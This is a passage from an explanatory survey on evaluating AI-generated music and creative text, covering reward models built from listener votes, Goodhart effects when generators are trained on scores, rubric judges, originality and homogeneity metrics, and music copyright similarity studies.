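The figures may not compare single votes. Ma and colleagues report that three annotators (four, according to one passage) relabelled all 500 pairs, but they don't say whether each new label was one person's choice or a majority decision. Their error range for musicality, 71.1 to 78.7 per cent, is about as wide as 500 comparisons would produce, which suggests one new label per pair. If that label was the majority choice of three people and the original was a single vote, the limit would be about 81 per cent.

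A separate check on other pairs did compare single votes, and annotators agreed about musicality in 72.4 per cent of 644 comparisons. By the same reasoning, this gives a limit of just under 84 per cent, so the best model's 78.2 per cent is probably not far from the limit. A model can exceed the rate at which two people agree because it can learn what most people prefer, while a single annotator sometimes votes with the minority.

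The Music Arena figures leave out some of the hardest cases. Ma and colleagues began with 2,800 logged comparisons and removed failed generations, ties and "both bad" votes, which left 1,340. They dropped the ties because people differ in how small a difference has to be before they call it a tie. This is a sensible reason, but the test now includes only votes that pick a winner, so it doesn't measure whether a scorer can identify pairs of clips that are equally good or both bad.

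### Votes on newer systems

Reward models can also go out of date. TuneJury's Music Arena training data ended in January 2026. It was right on only 53.7 per cent of 799 decisive votes from February and March, which covered several new systems, and Ma and colleagues' model was right on 56.1 per cent. TuneJury's accuracy recovered to 64.0 per cent on the votes from April.

Much of the problem was that TuneJury scored whole systems too high or too low. When listeners chose a clip by MusicGen-medium, an older model, TuneJury gave the other clip a higher score 84 per cent of the time. Kim and colleagues therefore left TuneJury unchanged and added a correction to each system's scores. Corrections based on about 100 recent votes raised accuracy on the February and March votes by about five points, but the same corrections didn't help in April.

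This kind of correction can't help a developer choose between two clips from the same system, since it changes both scores equally. It also requires new votes whenever important new systems appear, so a reward model reduces the need for listeners but doesn't eliminate it.

### Training a generator to raise its score

A developer can use a reward model to improve a generator, for example by making many clips and keeping the one with the highest score. The developer can also train the generator on its own best clips, or adjust the random noise from which it starts until the score rises. Kim and colleagues tried all three methods with TuneJury. The table shows results for the last two, with MAUVE Audio Divergence as the distance from a set of existing music and the CLAP score as the measure of fit to the prompt:

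| Generator and method | TuneJury score | Distance from existing music | Fit to the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| TangoFlux, adjusted noise | −0.98 → 0.58 | 4.26 → 2.05 | 0.150 → 0.193 |
| Stable Audio Open Small, adjusted noise | 0.16 → 0.40 | 1.07 → 1.57 | 0.196 → 0.189 |
| FluxAudio-S, training on its best clips | −0.26 → 0.15 | 1.76 → 2.43 | 0.092 → 0.116 |

TangoFlux started with the lowest score and improved on every measure. The other two models moved further from existing music as their scores rose. Kim and colleagues see this as an example of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to become less reliable once people use it as a target. Repeated rounds of training on FluxAudio-S produced worse results. Even with the gentlest setting, TuneJury's own score had fallen below its starting point by the third round.

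Kim and colleagues argue that the conflict between the measures is evidence that TuneJury captures a real preference, since random noise would not produce such a consistent pattern. The argument is weak, because a scorer that arbitrarily rated heavy bass higher would also move a generator's output steadily away from existing music. The changes in the table don't show that the music got worse either. As with Fréchet Audio Distance, a greater distance from existing music could mean that the clips are faulty or merely unusual, and no listeners compared the clips from before and after.

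In *MR-FLOWDPO*, Ziv, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked listeners for their judgements. They trained two generators to improve three automatic scores at once: fit to the prompt, production quality as rated by Audiobox-Aesthetics, and musical consistency. For each prompt, they chose pairs in which one clip beat the other on all three scores. They then used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes a generator more likely to produce the better clip of each pair and less likely to produce the worse one.

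Both generators became much worse by Fréchet Audio Distance, with the smaller one going from 2.70 to 6.47 and the larger from 4.96 to 11.26. Listeners still preferred the trained versions. Their share of wins exceeded their share of losses by 25 percentage points for the smaller generator (margin of error about 12 points) and 17 for the larger (about 10 points). At least in this case, moving away from the reference music did not make the output worse for listeners.

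Ziv and colleagues set an upper limit on their musical consistency score when choosing training clips, because very high values tended to come from silence or noise.

### One metric or a rubric

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric-Based Optimization for Text-to-Music Generation*, tested whether a broader target causes fewer problems than a single metric. They used an audio-language model, an AI model that can answer questions about an audio clip, to score music on a rubric with seven criteria: fit to the prompt, style and instruments, melody, rhythm, structure, production quality and overall musicality. The reward was a weighted average of the seven scores.

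In the first experiment, MusicGen-small, a small music generator, made six clips for each prompt. A metric or a rubric ranked them, and Wang and colleagues used DPO to train the generator towards the top two and away from the bottom two. They then measured the change in three scores:

| What ranked the clips | CLAP | SongEval | Audiobox-Aesthetics |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLAP | +0.013 | +0.051 | −0.187 |
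| SongEval | +0.005 | +0.195 | −0.345 |
| Audiobox-Aesthetics | −0.019 | −0.053 | +0.584 |
| Rubric scored by Music Flamingo | +0.006 | +0.010 | +0.035 |
| Rubric scored by Qwen2-Audio | +0.005 | +0.022 | +0.032 |
| Rubric scored by Qwen3-Omni | +0.001 | +0.003 | +0.031 |

Training on any one metric improved its score but worsened at least one of the others. All three rubric runs improved every score, but only slightly, so they may have avoided lowering any score partly because they changed the generator so little. Training a larger generator, ACE-Step, with another method and Qwen3-Omni's rubric scores produced bigger gains of 0.018 for CLAP, 0.106 for SongEval and 0.339 for Audiobox-Aesthetics. Wang and colleagues did not use that method with any of these three metrics as the only target, so it remains unclear whether a rubric would still have the advantage when training changes the generator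 more.

Rubrics can fail too. When Music Flamingo scored all seven criteria in one request, it gave the same number for every criterion on more than 98 per cent of clips. Training ACE-Step on those scores made all three metrics worse, although Music Flamingo's own ratings of the output rose. In another test, Qwen3-Omni judged whether clips were in the requested key. Its scores rose during training, but the share of clips in the right key did not. Training directly on a key detector raised accuracy from about 4 per cent to 13 per cent.

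Wang and colleagues also played seven listeners output from their best trained version of ACE-Step and from the untrained version. The listeners preferred the trained version in 36 of 52 judgements, or 69 per cent. A test that treats the judgements as independent gives p = 0.008, so the preference is unlikely to be chance. But the 95 per cent interval that allows for differences between listeners and between prompts runs from 48 to 89 per cent, which includes an even split.

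The number of judgements is also puzzling, because each listener was meant to rate at least ten pairs, for a total of at least 70. The test compared training on a rubric with no training, so it can't show that listeners prefer a rubric to a single metric.

### Language models as judges of writing

A developer can ask a language model to score a story or other text against a rubric. *Aggregate vs. Personalized Judges in Business Idea Evaluation* (Hirota, Taniguchi and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that such judges are sensitive to how the instructions are worded and can favour text that resembles their own. A judge with that bias might well score a smooth, generic story higher than a strange and better one.

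Professional writers may disagree with each other, which would make it hard to test a model by comparing its judgments with theirs. Hirota and colleagues cite a survey in which people judging creative text often agreed little, especially on novelty and emotional impact. A model might therefore match the judges' average score without matching any individual judge.

Hirota and colleagues studied this problem using business ideas. Experts scored 307 product ideas that AI systems had developed from patents, using six criteria such as technical validity, innovativeness and market size. The experts' agreement on exact scores was often close to zero. The team compared three kinds of AI judge. One received only the rubric, a second also received examples scored by other experts, and a third, the personalised judge, received examples scored by the expert it was meant to match.

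The personalised judge usually came closest to that expert. One expert gave an idea 2 for innovativeness because it was a known use of the technology. The personalised judge also gave it 2, while the judge given other experts' examples described the idea in similar terms but gave it 4.

This case could mean that personalised judges learn only how strict each expert is. Hirota and colleagues therefore also checked whether a judge's favourite half of the ideas matched the expert's, which doesn't depend on strictness. With nine examples, the personalised judge found 62 per cent of the expert's favourites for technical validity, while the judge given other experts' examples found 46 per cent. For market size, the figures were 67 and 49 per cent.

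For innovativeness, the criterion closest to creativity, the personalised judge did worse, at 56 per cent compared with 68. This is possibly because experts agreed about innovativeness more than about most other criteria, so other people's examples were more useful. Personalisation probably helps most where people have consistently different standards. The results may not carry over to fiction, where readers care about the writing as well as the idea.

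### More data, personal judges and the risk of sameness

Training on more human choices would probably improve reward models. Ma and colleagues' model predicted 64.3 per cent of Music Arena votes correctly after training on choices by Qwen3-Omni, and 71.4 per cent after further training on a few thousand human choices. But when the number of AI-generated labels rose from 32,000 to 110,000, accuracy on musicality fell from 78.2 to 76.1 per cent.

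People's disagreements limit how accurately a general model can predict their preferences, however much data it has. A personalised model could pass that limit by learning who prefers what. Music Arena's anonymous identifiers would let researchers try this with music, if enough people return and vote often. A personalised model would still be wrong when a listener changes her mind. It might also give low scores to unfamiliar music that she would come to enjoy, because it learns only from her past choices.

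Personal judges also don't produce a single ranking. A benchmark could use them to report what share of listeners each system pleases most, which would show the two audiences that a Bradley–Terry score hides. But a developer who wants one number would have to average across the judges again.

Training a generator on one score for everyone may make its outputs too similar. Suppose that 60 per cent of listeners like only dense arrangements and 40 per cent like only sparse ones. A generator that always makes dense arrangements pleases a random listener 60 per cent of the time. One that matches the audience, making 60 per cent dense and 40 per cent sparse arrangements, does so only 52 per cent of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). Training on the average score therefore favours the generator with no variety. Biases in the scoring model would add to this pressure. Ma and colleagues found that their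 model tended to score classical, jazz and pop higher than electronic or experimental music.

There is little direct evidence that this has happened in music generation. The studies that trained generators mostly measured how far the output moved from existing music, which can happen without the output becoming less varied. Kim and colleagues picked the highest-scoring of many clips for each prompt, and for the two generators where they checked variety, the selected clips became more varied as the number of candidates increased. But selecting clips doesn't change the generator, so this result is weak evidence of what repeated training would do.

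The case for personalisation is stronger for predicting choices than for keeping music varied. If developers only use personal judges to train one generator on their average score, the pressure towards sameness remains. That pressure would ease if the generator could respond to each listener's taste, or if developers also measured how much clips generated from the same prompt differ before and after training, using many clips each time.

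## Originality: new compared with what, and to whom

A generator can make ten very different bossa novas from one prompt, and all ten could still be ordinary. Variety is how much a system's outputs differ from each other, while originality is how much they differ from what already existed. Papers on generative AI use both words, along with novelty, surprise and creativity, and readers can easily confuse a score for one with a score for another.

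### Originality and its neighbours

Originality is newness relative to some body of earlier work. People usually also expect the new thing to have some value, so they rarely call a wrong note original. Novelty is newness alone. Surprise depends on what a listener expected at a particular moment, and diversity is the spread within a set of outputs. The standard definition of creativity, which the psychologists Mark Runco and Garrett Jaeger set out in 2012, requires both originality and effectiveness. In that definition, "originality" means only newness, and the requirement of effectiveness covers value.

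Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *One Model, Many Modes*, turn some of these notions into formulas for language models:

diversity = average distance between two outputs for the same prompt

novelty = average distance from an output to the nearest work in a reference set

Suppose a single number describes each piece of music, and the reference set contains pieces at 0 and 10. A system that produces a 0 half the time and a 10 half the time has a diversity of 5 and a novelty of 0, because it only repeats pieces in the reference set. A system that always produces a 5 has a diversity of 0 and a novelty of 5. Neither diversity nor novelty measures how good the music is, so Chen and colleagues measure quality separately.

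Their reference set consists of answers from an ordinary language model, so "novel" means unlike what that model usually writes. A cliché that the model never uses would count as novel.

### New to the maker, to history or to the listener

The British philosopher Margaret Boden distinguished ideas that are new to the person who has them from ideas that nobody has had before. A piano student who works out a chord substitution for herself has had a new idea in the first sense, even if jazz pianists have used it for eighty years. Ideas that nobody has had before make up a minority of the ideas that are new to the people who have them.

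It isn't obvious who the maker of AI music is. If it is the model, "new to the maker" presumably means absent from the training data, which comes fairly close to "new in history" for a model trained on a large share of recorded music. If it is the user who wrote the prompt, the standard is much lower, because almost any competent bossa nova could be new to someone who has heard only a few.

Listeners differ in the same way, and their surprise can be calculated. A chord that a listener expects with probability p carries −log₂ p bits of surprise. Suppose a song moves to a chord that a pop listener would expect at that point once in 64 times and a jazz listener would expect once in 4 times. The chord carries 6 bits of surprise for the pop listener and 2 bits for the jazz listener, and neither listener is mistaken.

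A program that calculates surprise usually gets its probabilities from a model trained on a collection of music. Its score estimates how surprising a piece would be to a listener who had heard only that collection.

A high score isn't valuable in itself. If a program picks each note at random from the twelve in an octave, every note carries log₂ 12, or about 3.6 bits, even for a listener who knows exactly how the program works. That is the highest average surprise possible for this listener with twelve notes. The melody would almost certainly be new, but few people would want to hear it twice, and one random melody sounds much like another.

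Boden's criteria for creativity are value, novelty and surprise. In *Evaluating AI Musical Creativity*, Rossignol, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026) propose separate metrics for measuring each in music. They argue that a piece can be far from existing music and still predictable from one moment to the next, as a steady drone on an invented scale would be. A piece in a familiar style can also keep breaking the listener's expectations.

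Listeners may not distinguish novelty from surprise. Rossignol and colleagues cite a study in which 43 people judged unfinished pieces made with a composing assistant. Participants' ratings of novelty and surprise were statistically indistinguishable, and their ratings of value and novelty were enough to predict how creative they found a piece. Rossignol and colleagues respond that novelty and surprise are hard to separate by introspection, especially in unfinished music, and that a program might be able to separate them in finished pieces. This is still a conjecture, because Rossignol and colleagues haven't tested their metrics against human judgements.

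### A new Bach chorale and an old *Don Quixote*

Suppose a model writes a flawless four-part chorale that Bach could have written but didn't. It is new compared with every existing chorale, since none has the same notes, but its style is about three hundred years old. The same notes written in 1600 would have been astonishing.

Lerch and colleagues quote the music theorist Martin Rohrmeier, who asks whether replicating a style is creative at all. One answer they discuss treats the task as a problem to solve, and compares how well a program and a person harmonise a given melody under strict rules. They object that this leaves out much of what people mean by creativity, including exploring a range of musical possibilities and changing that range. The objection is fair, but a chorale could still contain an inner voice that no student or earlier composer had thought of for that melody. It would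 then be an original solution in an unoriginal style.

The Argentine writer Jorge Luis Borges imagined a harder case in his story *Pierre Menard, Author of the Quixote* (1939). Menard, a twentieth-century Frenchman, sets out to write parts of *Don Quixote* without copying them, and produces passages that match Cervantes's word for word. The narrator finds Menard's version richer. He reads a conventional phrase about history as a startling modern idea, and he finds the Spanish, which was ordinary for Cervantes, archaic and affected in Menard. Borges is at least partly joking, but the narrator is right that writing those words in 1605 was a different achievement from writing them three centuries later.

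A metric for text has the same problem. The Creativity Index, from *AI as Humanity's Salieri* (2024), measures how much of a text can't be pieced together from phrases on the web. For each phrase length above a minimum, a program finds the share of the text's words that occur in phrases missing from the web collection, then adds up the shares. A text already in the collection scores zero, so before scoring an older human text, the researchers remove every document that copies or quotes it.

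Under this rule, Cervantes would get credit for his phrases once the copies of *Don Quixote* were removed, while Menard's identical words would score zero if the copies were kept. The formula doesn't determine which treatment to use, so someone has to decide first whose work is being scored and what came before it.

### How programs score originality

Psychologists often test originality with the alternate uses task, in which people list unusual uses for a common object such as a shovel. The oldest automatic method scores an answer by its semantic distance from the object, which is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between their embeddings. *The Effect of Idea Elaboration on the Automatic Assessment of Idea Originality* (Domanti, Agnoli and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of using a shovel to "fling tennis balls for a dog to chase". The angle is 68 degrees and its cosine is 0.37, so the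 distance is 0.63.

Semantic distance compares an answer with the question, not with other people's answers, so if everyone suggested flinging tennis balls, each answer would still score 0.63. Nonsense can also score well because it is barely related to shovels. Research cited by Domanti and colleagues found that semantic distance had a correlation of only 0.20 with human ratings, compared with up to 0.81 for OCSAI, a language model trained on thousands of human-rated answers.

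Chen and colleagues deal with the first problem by measuring the distance to the nearest existing work. As with Fréchet Audio Distance, though, the score depends on the reference set and embedding.

For text, a program can instead count how rare the phrases are. Saakyan, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Death of the Novel(ty)*, tested this with 26 professional writers, who read passages from *New Yorker* fiction and from AI models. The writers judged whether selected expressions made sense on their own, fitted the context and seemed novel, and an expression counted as creative only if it met all three conditions. Most of the AI passages came from two open models, OLMo and OLMo-2, whose training data is public, so the researchers could check how rare each phrase was in that data.

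Rarer phrases were more likely to be judged creative, with the odds roughly doubling for each standard deviation of rarity. Even so, judges rated the rarest quarter of expressions as creative only about 9 per cent of the time, and about a quarter of the creative expressions were more common than average. One was "Even when you're here, you're not here", in which every phrase is plain and the effect comes from the story around it.

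The figure of 91 per cent sounds worse than it is, because the writers marked only 7 per cent of the preselected expressions as novel. Rarity is a real but weak sign of creativity, and training a model to use rarer phrases would probably produce strange prose. In the two open models' text, rarer phrases were less likely to fit their context, while in the human passages rarity made no detectable difference.

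### Longer answers and higher scores

A language model can also rate originality directly, but it may reward how an idea is written up. Domanti and colleagues collected 4,813 uses for a shoe and a fork from 81 psychology students and ChatGPT-4o. The answers were scored by two trained raters, OCSAI, a similar model called CLAUS, and ChatGPT-4o itself. The automatic scorers then rated a second version of each answer, cut down to its core idea. The "portable Zen garden" answer, for example, would lose the details about fine sand, pebbles and a toothpick rake.

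The table gives average scores out of 5. For each scorer, the researchers divided the students into a more original half and a less original half.

| Scorer and version | More original students | ChatGPT-4o | Less original students |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, full answers | 2.11 | 1.99 | 1.96 |
| OCSAI, full answers | 2.70 | 2.87 | 2.62 |
| OCSAI, core ideas | 2.80 | 2.77 | 2.46 |
| CLAUS, full answers | 3.09 | 3.31 | 2.96 |
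| CLAUS, core ideas | 3.10 | 3.02 | 2.95 |
| ChatGPT-4o, full answers | 3.07 | 3.49 | 2.37 |
| ChatGPT-4o, core ideas | 2.78 | 2.06 | 2.04 |

All three programs rated ChatGPT-4o highest on the full answers and the more original students highest on the core ideas, though the difference for OCSAI was marginal. ChatGPT-4o's rating of its own ideas fell by 1.43 points when the detail was removed. The programs apparently rated ChatGPT-4o's full answers higher in large part because they were more elaborate.

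The comparison with people is less reliable. Each scorer's own ratings determined which students counted as more original, which favours that half in the comparison with ChatGPT-4o. If the two halves gave about the same number of answers, the students as a whole would average about 2.63 from OCSAI for their core ideas, below ChatGPT-4o's 2.77. The CLAUS scores would be about equal, and only the scores given by ChatGPT-4o would be clearly higher for the students. The human raters gave 94 per cent of answers a score of 2, so their ranking rests on a small number of answers. They also never scored the core ideas, so detail might have influenced their ratings too.

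Reducing an answer to its core idea works when the task is to list uses for a fork, but it would be a poor way to judge a song. Two songs with the same chords and theme can differ in originality because of how the singer and arranger elaborate them.

### Where models and people part on pictures

Orwig and Beaty (2026), in *How LLMs See Creativity*, asked six AI models with no training for the task to rate the creativity of 1,500 hand-drawn sketches and 992 images that DALL-E 3 had made from people's ideas. The models' ratings correlated with human ratings at 0.29 to 0.68 for the sketches and 0.57 to 0.68 for the AI images.

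The best of these results is better than it looks, because the human ratings of the AI images had a reliability of 0.66. If that figure describes the average of the three raters, even a perfect predictor of people's underlying judgement would correlate with their scores at only about 0.81 (the square root of 0.66).

The models were too generous to the AI images and too harsh on the sketches:

| Average creativity rating out of 5 | People | Six models |
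|---|---|---|
| AI images | 2.39 | 2.67 to 3.63 |
| Hand-drawn sketches | 2.95 | 1.79 to 2.19 |

The models were told to judge the idea behind each sketch and not its artistic quality, but they seem to have marked the sketches down for being simple. People also tended to rate simpler sketches lower. Their ratings had a correlation of 0.64 with edge density, a measure of how much of the picture is covered by sharp lines. After allowing for edge density, the models' correlations with people fell to between 0.17 and 0.56, so some of the apparent agreement about creativity was agreement about how much someone had drawn.

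Three of the models also wrote out their reasoning, which Orwig and Beaty sorted sentence by sentence. When a model wrote more about originality, it tended to give a lower rating than people did. When it wrote more about visual quality, it tended to give a higher one, especially for the AI images. Writing out the reasoning did not bring any model's ratings noticeably closer to people's, and it moved one model's further away.

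An organiser therefore shouldn't use these scores unadjusted to compare human sketches with AI images. Ranking sketches against each other is safer, because the general harshness affects all of them.

### Similar answers from different models

Scoring answers one at a time can't show that thousands of users are getting the same idea. In *We're Different, We're the Same*, Wenger and Kenett (2025) gave three creativity tests to 102 people and to language models from seven developers. On the alternate uses task, the models' answers were about as original as people's by semantic distance (0.711 and 0.696). But the average distance between two models' answers was 0.459, compared with 0.738 between two people's. Counting only one-word answers narrowed the gap (0.708 compared with 0.850), so the models' phrasing explains some of it but not all.

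Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, found a similar pattern in answers to real users' requests. They gave 100 open-ended prompts to more than 70 models and collected 50 answers to each prompt from each model. For the 25 models they report in detail, the average similarity among one model's answers to a prompt was above 0.8 in 79 per cent of cases. Different models also gave similar answers. When asked for a metaphor about time, most compared it to a river.

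It is hard to decide how similar the answers ought to be. Jiang and colleagues report a similarity of 0.1 to 0.2 between answers to unrelated prompts, but only as a guide to the scale, not as a matched baseline. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, looked for a fairer comparison in the same data. They took pairs of answers that responded to one prompt but expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Even these pairs had a median similarity of about 0.7, and 20 to 32 per cent of them were above 0.8.

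Some excess similarity remains. In one of Jiang and colleagues' tests, 61 per cent of pairs had a similarity above 0.8, two to three times the rate for pairs with different ideas. Schaeffer and colleagues collected 750 new metaphors about time from 15 models, and 80.5 per cent of them used a river. They don't dispute that the metaphors are concentrated, but they object that nobody knows how often people given the same prompt would write about rivers, and the metaphor is at least as old as Heraclitus. They tried to collect human answers online but suspected that most of the submissions came from language models.

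Wenger and Kenett included a human baseline, and their results favour the view that models really are more alike than people are. However, their tests were short, and the models they tested date from 2024.

Newer models don't seem to have become more varied. Patel, Crossman and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?*, compared 68 models released between March 2023 and July 2026. The average distance between models from different companies fell from about 0.50 to below 0.40 on the alternate uses task, and from about 0.34 to just above 0.32 on Jiang and colleagues' prompts. For the alternate uses task, they compared each model's whole list of uses as a single text and didn't control for length, so longer lists could have made newer models look more alike.

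Prompts also affect the result. Moon, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Homogeneity*, asked a model to answer as a carefully varied set of characters, which raised its diversity score on the alternate uses task by 79 per cent and its originality score by 26 per cent. Wenger and Kenett promised their models an imaginary $200 for the most creative answers, and the distance between models rose from 0.459 to 0.576, still well short of the human figure. A diversity score describes a model together with its prompt, so a benchmark needs to specify both.

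### Sameness in generated music

Keating, Schaffer and colleagues (2026), in *MADlibs*, looked for sameness in the output of three open music generators: MusicGen, ACE-Step and DiffRhythm. They used five kinds of prompt, ranging from blank prompts to random musical words arranged in the grammar of real captions, and gave each generator 10,000 prompts of each kind. They then used programs to measure features such as key, tempo, instruments and silences, and compared them with those of 10,000 human-made tracks from the MTG-Jamendo collection.

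This design includes the human baseline that the metaphor study lacked. For a feature such as tempo, the researchers can divide a generator's range by the range in the human tracks. If the middle 90 per cent of human tracks span 80 beats per minute and a generator's span 40, the ratio is 0.5. The researchers also compared the gap between different generators given the same kind of prompt with the gap between different kinds of prompt given to the same generator.

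The choice of generator affected the music more than the kind of prompt did. Generators defaulted to particular tempos, overused standard band line-ups and failed to leave silences.

Some of the differences may come from the set-up. MusicGen's clips lasted 30 seconds and the others lasted 90, and a short clip has less room for a long pause. Many of the prompts were also random strings that no user would write. The study's account of sameness is still more useful than one overall score, because a developer can address missing silences.

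### Originality depends on more than the output

In Borges's story, Menard's words are identical to Cervantes's, but the two texts aren't equally original. Originality must therefore depend on something besides the output, such as what existed before, who made the work or who is listening, so a benchmark that receives only an audio file can't measure it.

The argument is sound, and it would be hard to reject without saying that a tune is just as original the thousandth time someone writes it. But it rules out less than it may seem to. A child's height doesn't show whether she is tall for her age, yet a doctor with a growth chart can answer the question easily. A benchmark can do the same by stating what it compares the output with, and the right comparison depends on the purpose:

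| Question | Comparison class |
|---|---|
| Has the model gone beyond what it learned from? | Its training data |
| Will this track stand out in an advertising campaign? | Music from competitors' recent adverts |
| Will users who type the same prompt get different songs? | The model's other outputs for that prompt |
| Has this listener heard anything like it? | Her listening history |

A song can score well for originality against one set of music and badly against another without the two scores conflicting. A conventional bossa nova, for example, might stand out among adverts full of electronic pop but bore someone who knows João Gilberto's records well.

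Even a critic who simply calls a song original presumably has a comparison in mind, roughly everything earlier that people in the tradition could have known. In practice, nobody can assemble that collection, least of all for music that was never recorded.

Even with a fixed comparison class, a score measures only novelty. Random notes would be far from all four classes in the table, so the organiser would still need listeners to say whether a novel piece was worth hearing. She would also have to choose which differences count, since a song can be new only in its rhythm.

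Comparison classes also go out of date. A benchmark whose reference set ended in 2026 would keep rating a later style as original for years after it had been widely copied. The organiser could add new music every year, but a system's score might then fall even if its output stayed the same, so she would have to rescore old systems before comparing them with new ones.

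## Derivativeness: influence, imitation and copying

Derivativeness is dependence on particular earlier works or on a style. A generated bossa nova whose tune comes from one well-known song can still get a good novelty score because its sound is unusual. Listeners may mind the dependence because they wanted something fresh, and musicians may mind it because they want credit or payment.

### Dependence and resemblance

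The word "derivative" covers several relations that need different evidence:

| Relation | Example | What would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Influence | A song would have been different without an earlier record | Evidence of how the song was made |
| Imitation of a style | A song has the syncopated guitar and hushed voice of many bossa novas | Features shared with a whole group of works |
| Close similarity to one work | Two songs have nearly the same melody | A comparison of the two songs |
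| Memorisation | A model reproduces part of a recording it was trained on | A close match, plus evidence that it came from the training data |

Anyone can check whether two finished works are closely similar by comparing them, but the comparison can only suggest influence or memorisation, because those depend on where a work came from.

A work can therefore be derivative without copying anything. A model trained on João Gilberto's records could produce a song in his manner with a new melody, new words and new chords. The song would not be especially close to any single record, but it might not exist without him. Copyright law mostly allows this. *Perceptual and automated estimates of infringement in 40 music copyright cases* (Yuan, Cronin and colleagues, 2023) explains that many blues songs share a scale, a 12-bar chord progression and a way of singing, and that copying these is not infringement.

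Works can also be similar without one being derived from the other. In *Selle v. Gibb*, a songwriter sued the Bee Gees over "How Deep Is Your Love". The melodies were very similar, but the Bee Gees won because they were so unlikely to have heard his song. Under US law, two people who independently write the same song each get a copyright in it.

A company that trained its model on millions of recordings can rarely use this defence. But the presence of a disputed song in the training data doesn't show that it affected a particular output. If a generated song uses a chord progression found in thousands of training tracks, removing any one of those tracks would probably make no difference.

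### Forty copyright cases

In the United States, juries use the lay listener test to decide whether two songs are too similar. Jurors judge as ordinary listeners, from their overall impression, whether the defendant took something original from the plaintiff. Judges instruct them to ignore whatever is common in the genre, but don't say how much weight to give melody, rhythm or any other feature.

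Yuan and colleagues gave a version of this test to 51 people. They used 40 copyright disputes from 1915 to 2018, 30 from the United States and the rest from six other jurisdictions. The outcome was infringement in 18 and no infringement in 22. Participants read instructions adapted from those given to real juries, then compared the disputed passages, which lasted 25 seconds on average. They rated the similarity of each pair from 1 to 5 and said whether the second song infringed the copyright of the first.

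Twenty-eight people heard the original recordings. The other 23 heard only the melodies, played by a computer piano in the same key and at the same tempo, and read the lyrics separately.

| Version | Individual judgements that matched the outcome |
|---|---|
| Full audio | 57.9% |
| Melody only | 57.5% |
| Lyrics only | 51.5% |

These results are poor, since answering "no infringement" every time would have matched 55 per cent of the 40 outcomes. The researchers had expected the melodies to give the best match, because courts have traditionally treated melody as the most important feature. But people did no better with the melody alone than with the whole recording.

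The similarity ratings were more informative than the yes-or-no answers. When Yuan and colleagues averaged the ratings of the full recordings and sorted the pairs using the best cut-off, the results matched the outcome in 83 per cent of cases. Averaged lyrics ratings still did no better than chance.

People who were right 58 per cent of the time could still produce an average that was right 83 per cent of the time. Suppose that 30 per cent of listeners said "infringement" for every infringing pair and 20 per cent said it for every other pair. Individual answers would be right 57.5 per cent of the time, because most listeners would miss the infringement. But a researcher who set the cut-off at 25 per cent would classify all 40 cases correctly. The real participants were similarly reluctant to find infringement, though they tended to give infringing pairs higher similarity ratings.

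### Counting shared notes

The researchers compared their listeners with an algorithm called percent melodic identity. It moves both melodies into the same key and ignores rhythm by treating every note as equally long. It then lines the melodies up, leaving gaps where that produces a better match, and counts the positions where the notes are identical:

percent melodic identity = 100 × identical notes / average length of the two melodies

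If melodies of 16 and 20 notes share 8 notes, the score is 8 divided by their average length of 18, or 44.4 per cent. This is just below 44.6 per cent, the best cut-off for the 40 cases, so the algorithm would clear the pair of copying. One more shared note would raise the score to 50 per cent and reverse the result.

The algorithm matched the outcome in 30 cases, or 75 per cent. It identified 14 of the 18 infringing songs and wrongly flagged 6 of the 22 others. A second program, Musly, which mainly compares timbre and rhythm, matched the outcome in 27.

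The listeners beat the melody algorithm by only three cases. Both figures are also inflated, because the researchers chose each cut-off to fit the cases they tested it on. With cut-offs from two earlier studies, the melody algorithm matched only 27 or 28 cases. Nobody has tested the listeners' cut-off on new cases, and an average of 28 people's ratings is not the same as one person's verdict.

The algorithm's scores tracked people's ratings fairly well for isolated melodies (a correlation of 0.77) but less well for full recordings (0.41). A change of voice and arrangement can hide a borrowed tune from people who aren't listening for it. In the dispute over George Harrison's "My Sweet Lord", the judge decided that Harrison had unconsciously copied "He's So Fine", and more than half the notes match, but participants who heard the recordings gave the pair an average similarity below 2 out of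 5.

### Did the listeners agree with each other?

Accuracy varied much more between cases than between participants, so Yuan and colleagues suggest that the variation came mainly from the cases rather than from differences in how people perceive similarity.

However, similar average accuracy doesn't show that people agreed. Suppose that, out of 40 cases, one listener is right only about the first 20 and another only about the last 20. Both are 50 per cent accurate, yet they gave opposite answers in every case.

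The wide variation between cases is better evidence of agreement, but it shows only some agreement. If 28 people had answered by tossing coins, the share of correct answers would usually have fallen within about nine percentage points of 50. A much wider spread means that certain pairs led many listeners to the same answer. But in any case where about half were right, the listeners were evenly split. A statistic such as Krippendorff's alpha, calculated from the individual answers, would measure their overall agreement.

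In the team's earlier pilot study, twenty people judged 17 disputed pairs of songs and some unrelated pairs, which the researchers made by matching the plaintiff's song from one case with the defendant's song from another. The participants were right about nearly all the unrelated pairs but only 50 to 60 per cent of the disputed ones. People can easily tell when two songs are unrelated, and most of the difficulty is in judging disputed pairs.

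The participants were also unusual judges of these songs, since 48 of the 51 were native speakers of Chinese and most of the lyrics were in English. They reported knowing English, but reading in a second language could have made the lyrics test harder. Musicians and non-musicians did about equally well, although with only 11 musicians the study could easily have missed a difference.

### Court decisions as ground truth

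Listeners can disagree with a court without being mistaken, because courts consider facts that participants never heard, such as whether the defendant knew the earlier song. Courts also exclude material too common to own. In *Vargas v. Pfizer*, the drum patterns and drum sounds were nearly identical, but the judge dismissed the claim because the patterns were commonplace and Pfizer's composer could have arrived at them independently.

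Courts can also get a case wrong, or at least reach a verdict that experts still dispute. A jury decided that Robin Thicke and Pharrell Williams's "Blurred Lines" infringed Marvin Gaye's "Got to Give It Up", at a cost of more than $5 million. The two "signature phrases" at the centre of the case have a melodic identity of 45 per cent. That is almost exactly the algorithm's cut-off, and not clearly higher than the figure for two random melodies from the same scales. One of the three appeal judges dissented, and courts later rejected comparable claims against Led Zeppelin and Katy Perry.

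Lawsuits are also a biased sample, because people tend to settle or drop the obvious cases. The study did include one such case, *Harumaki Gohan v. Mori*, in which the melodies were 100 per cent identical and the publisher admitted infringement and dismissed the songwriter without a court ruling. With more cases like it, both the listeners and the algorithm would presumably have scored higher.

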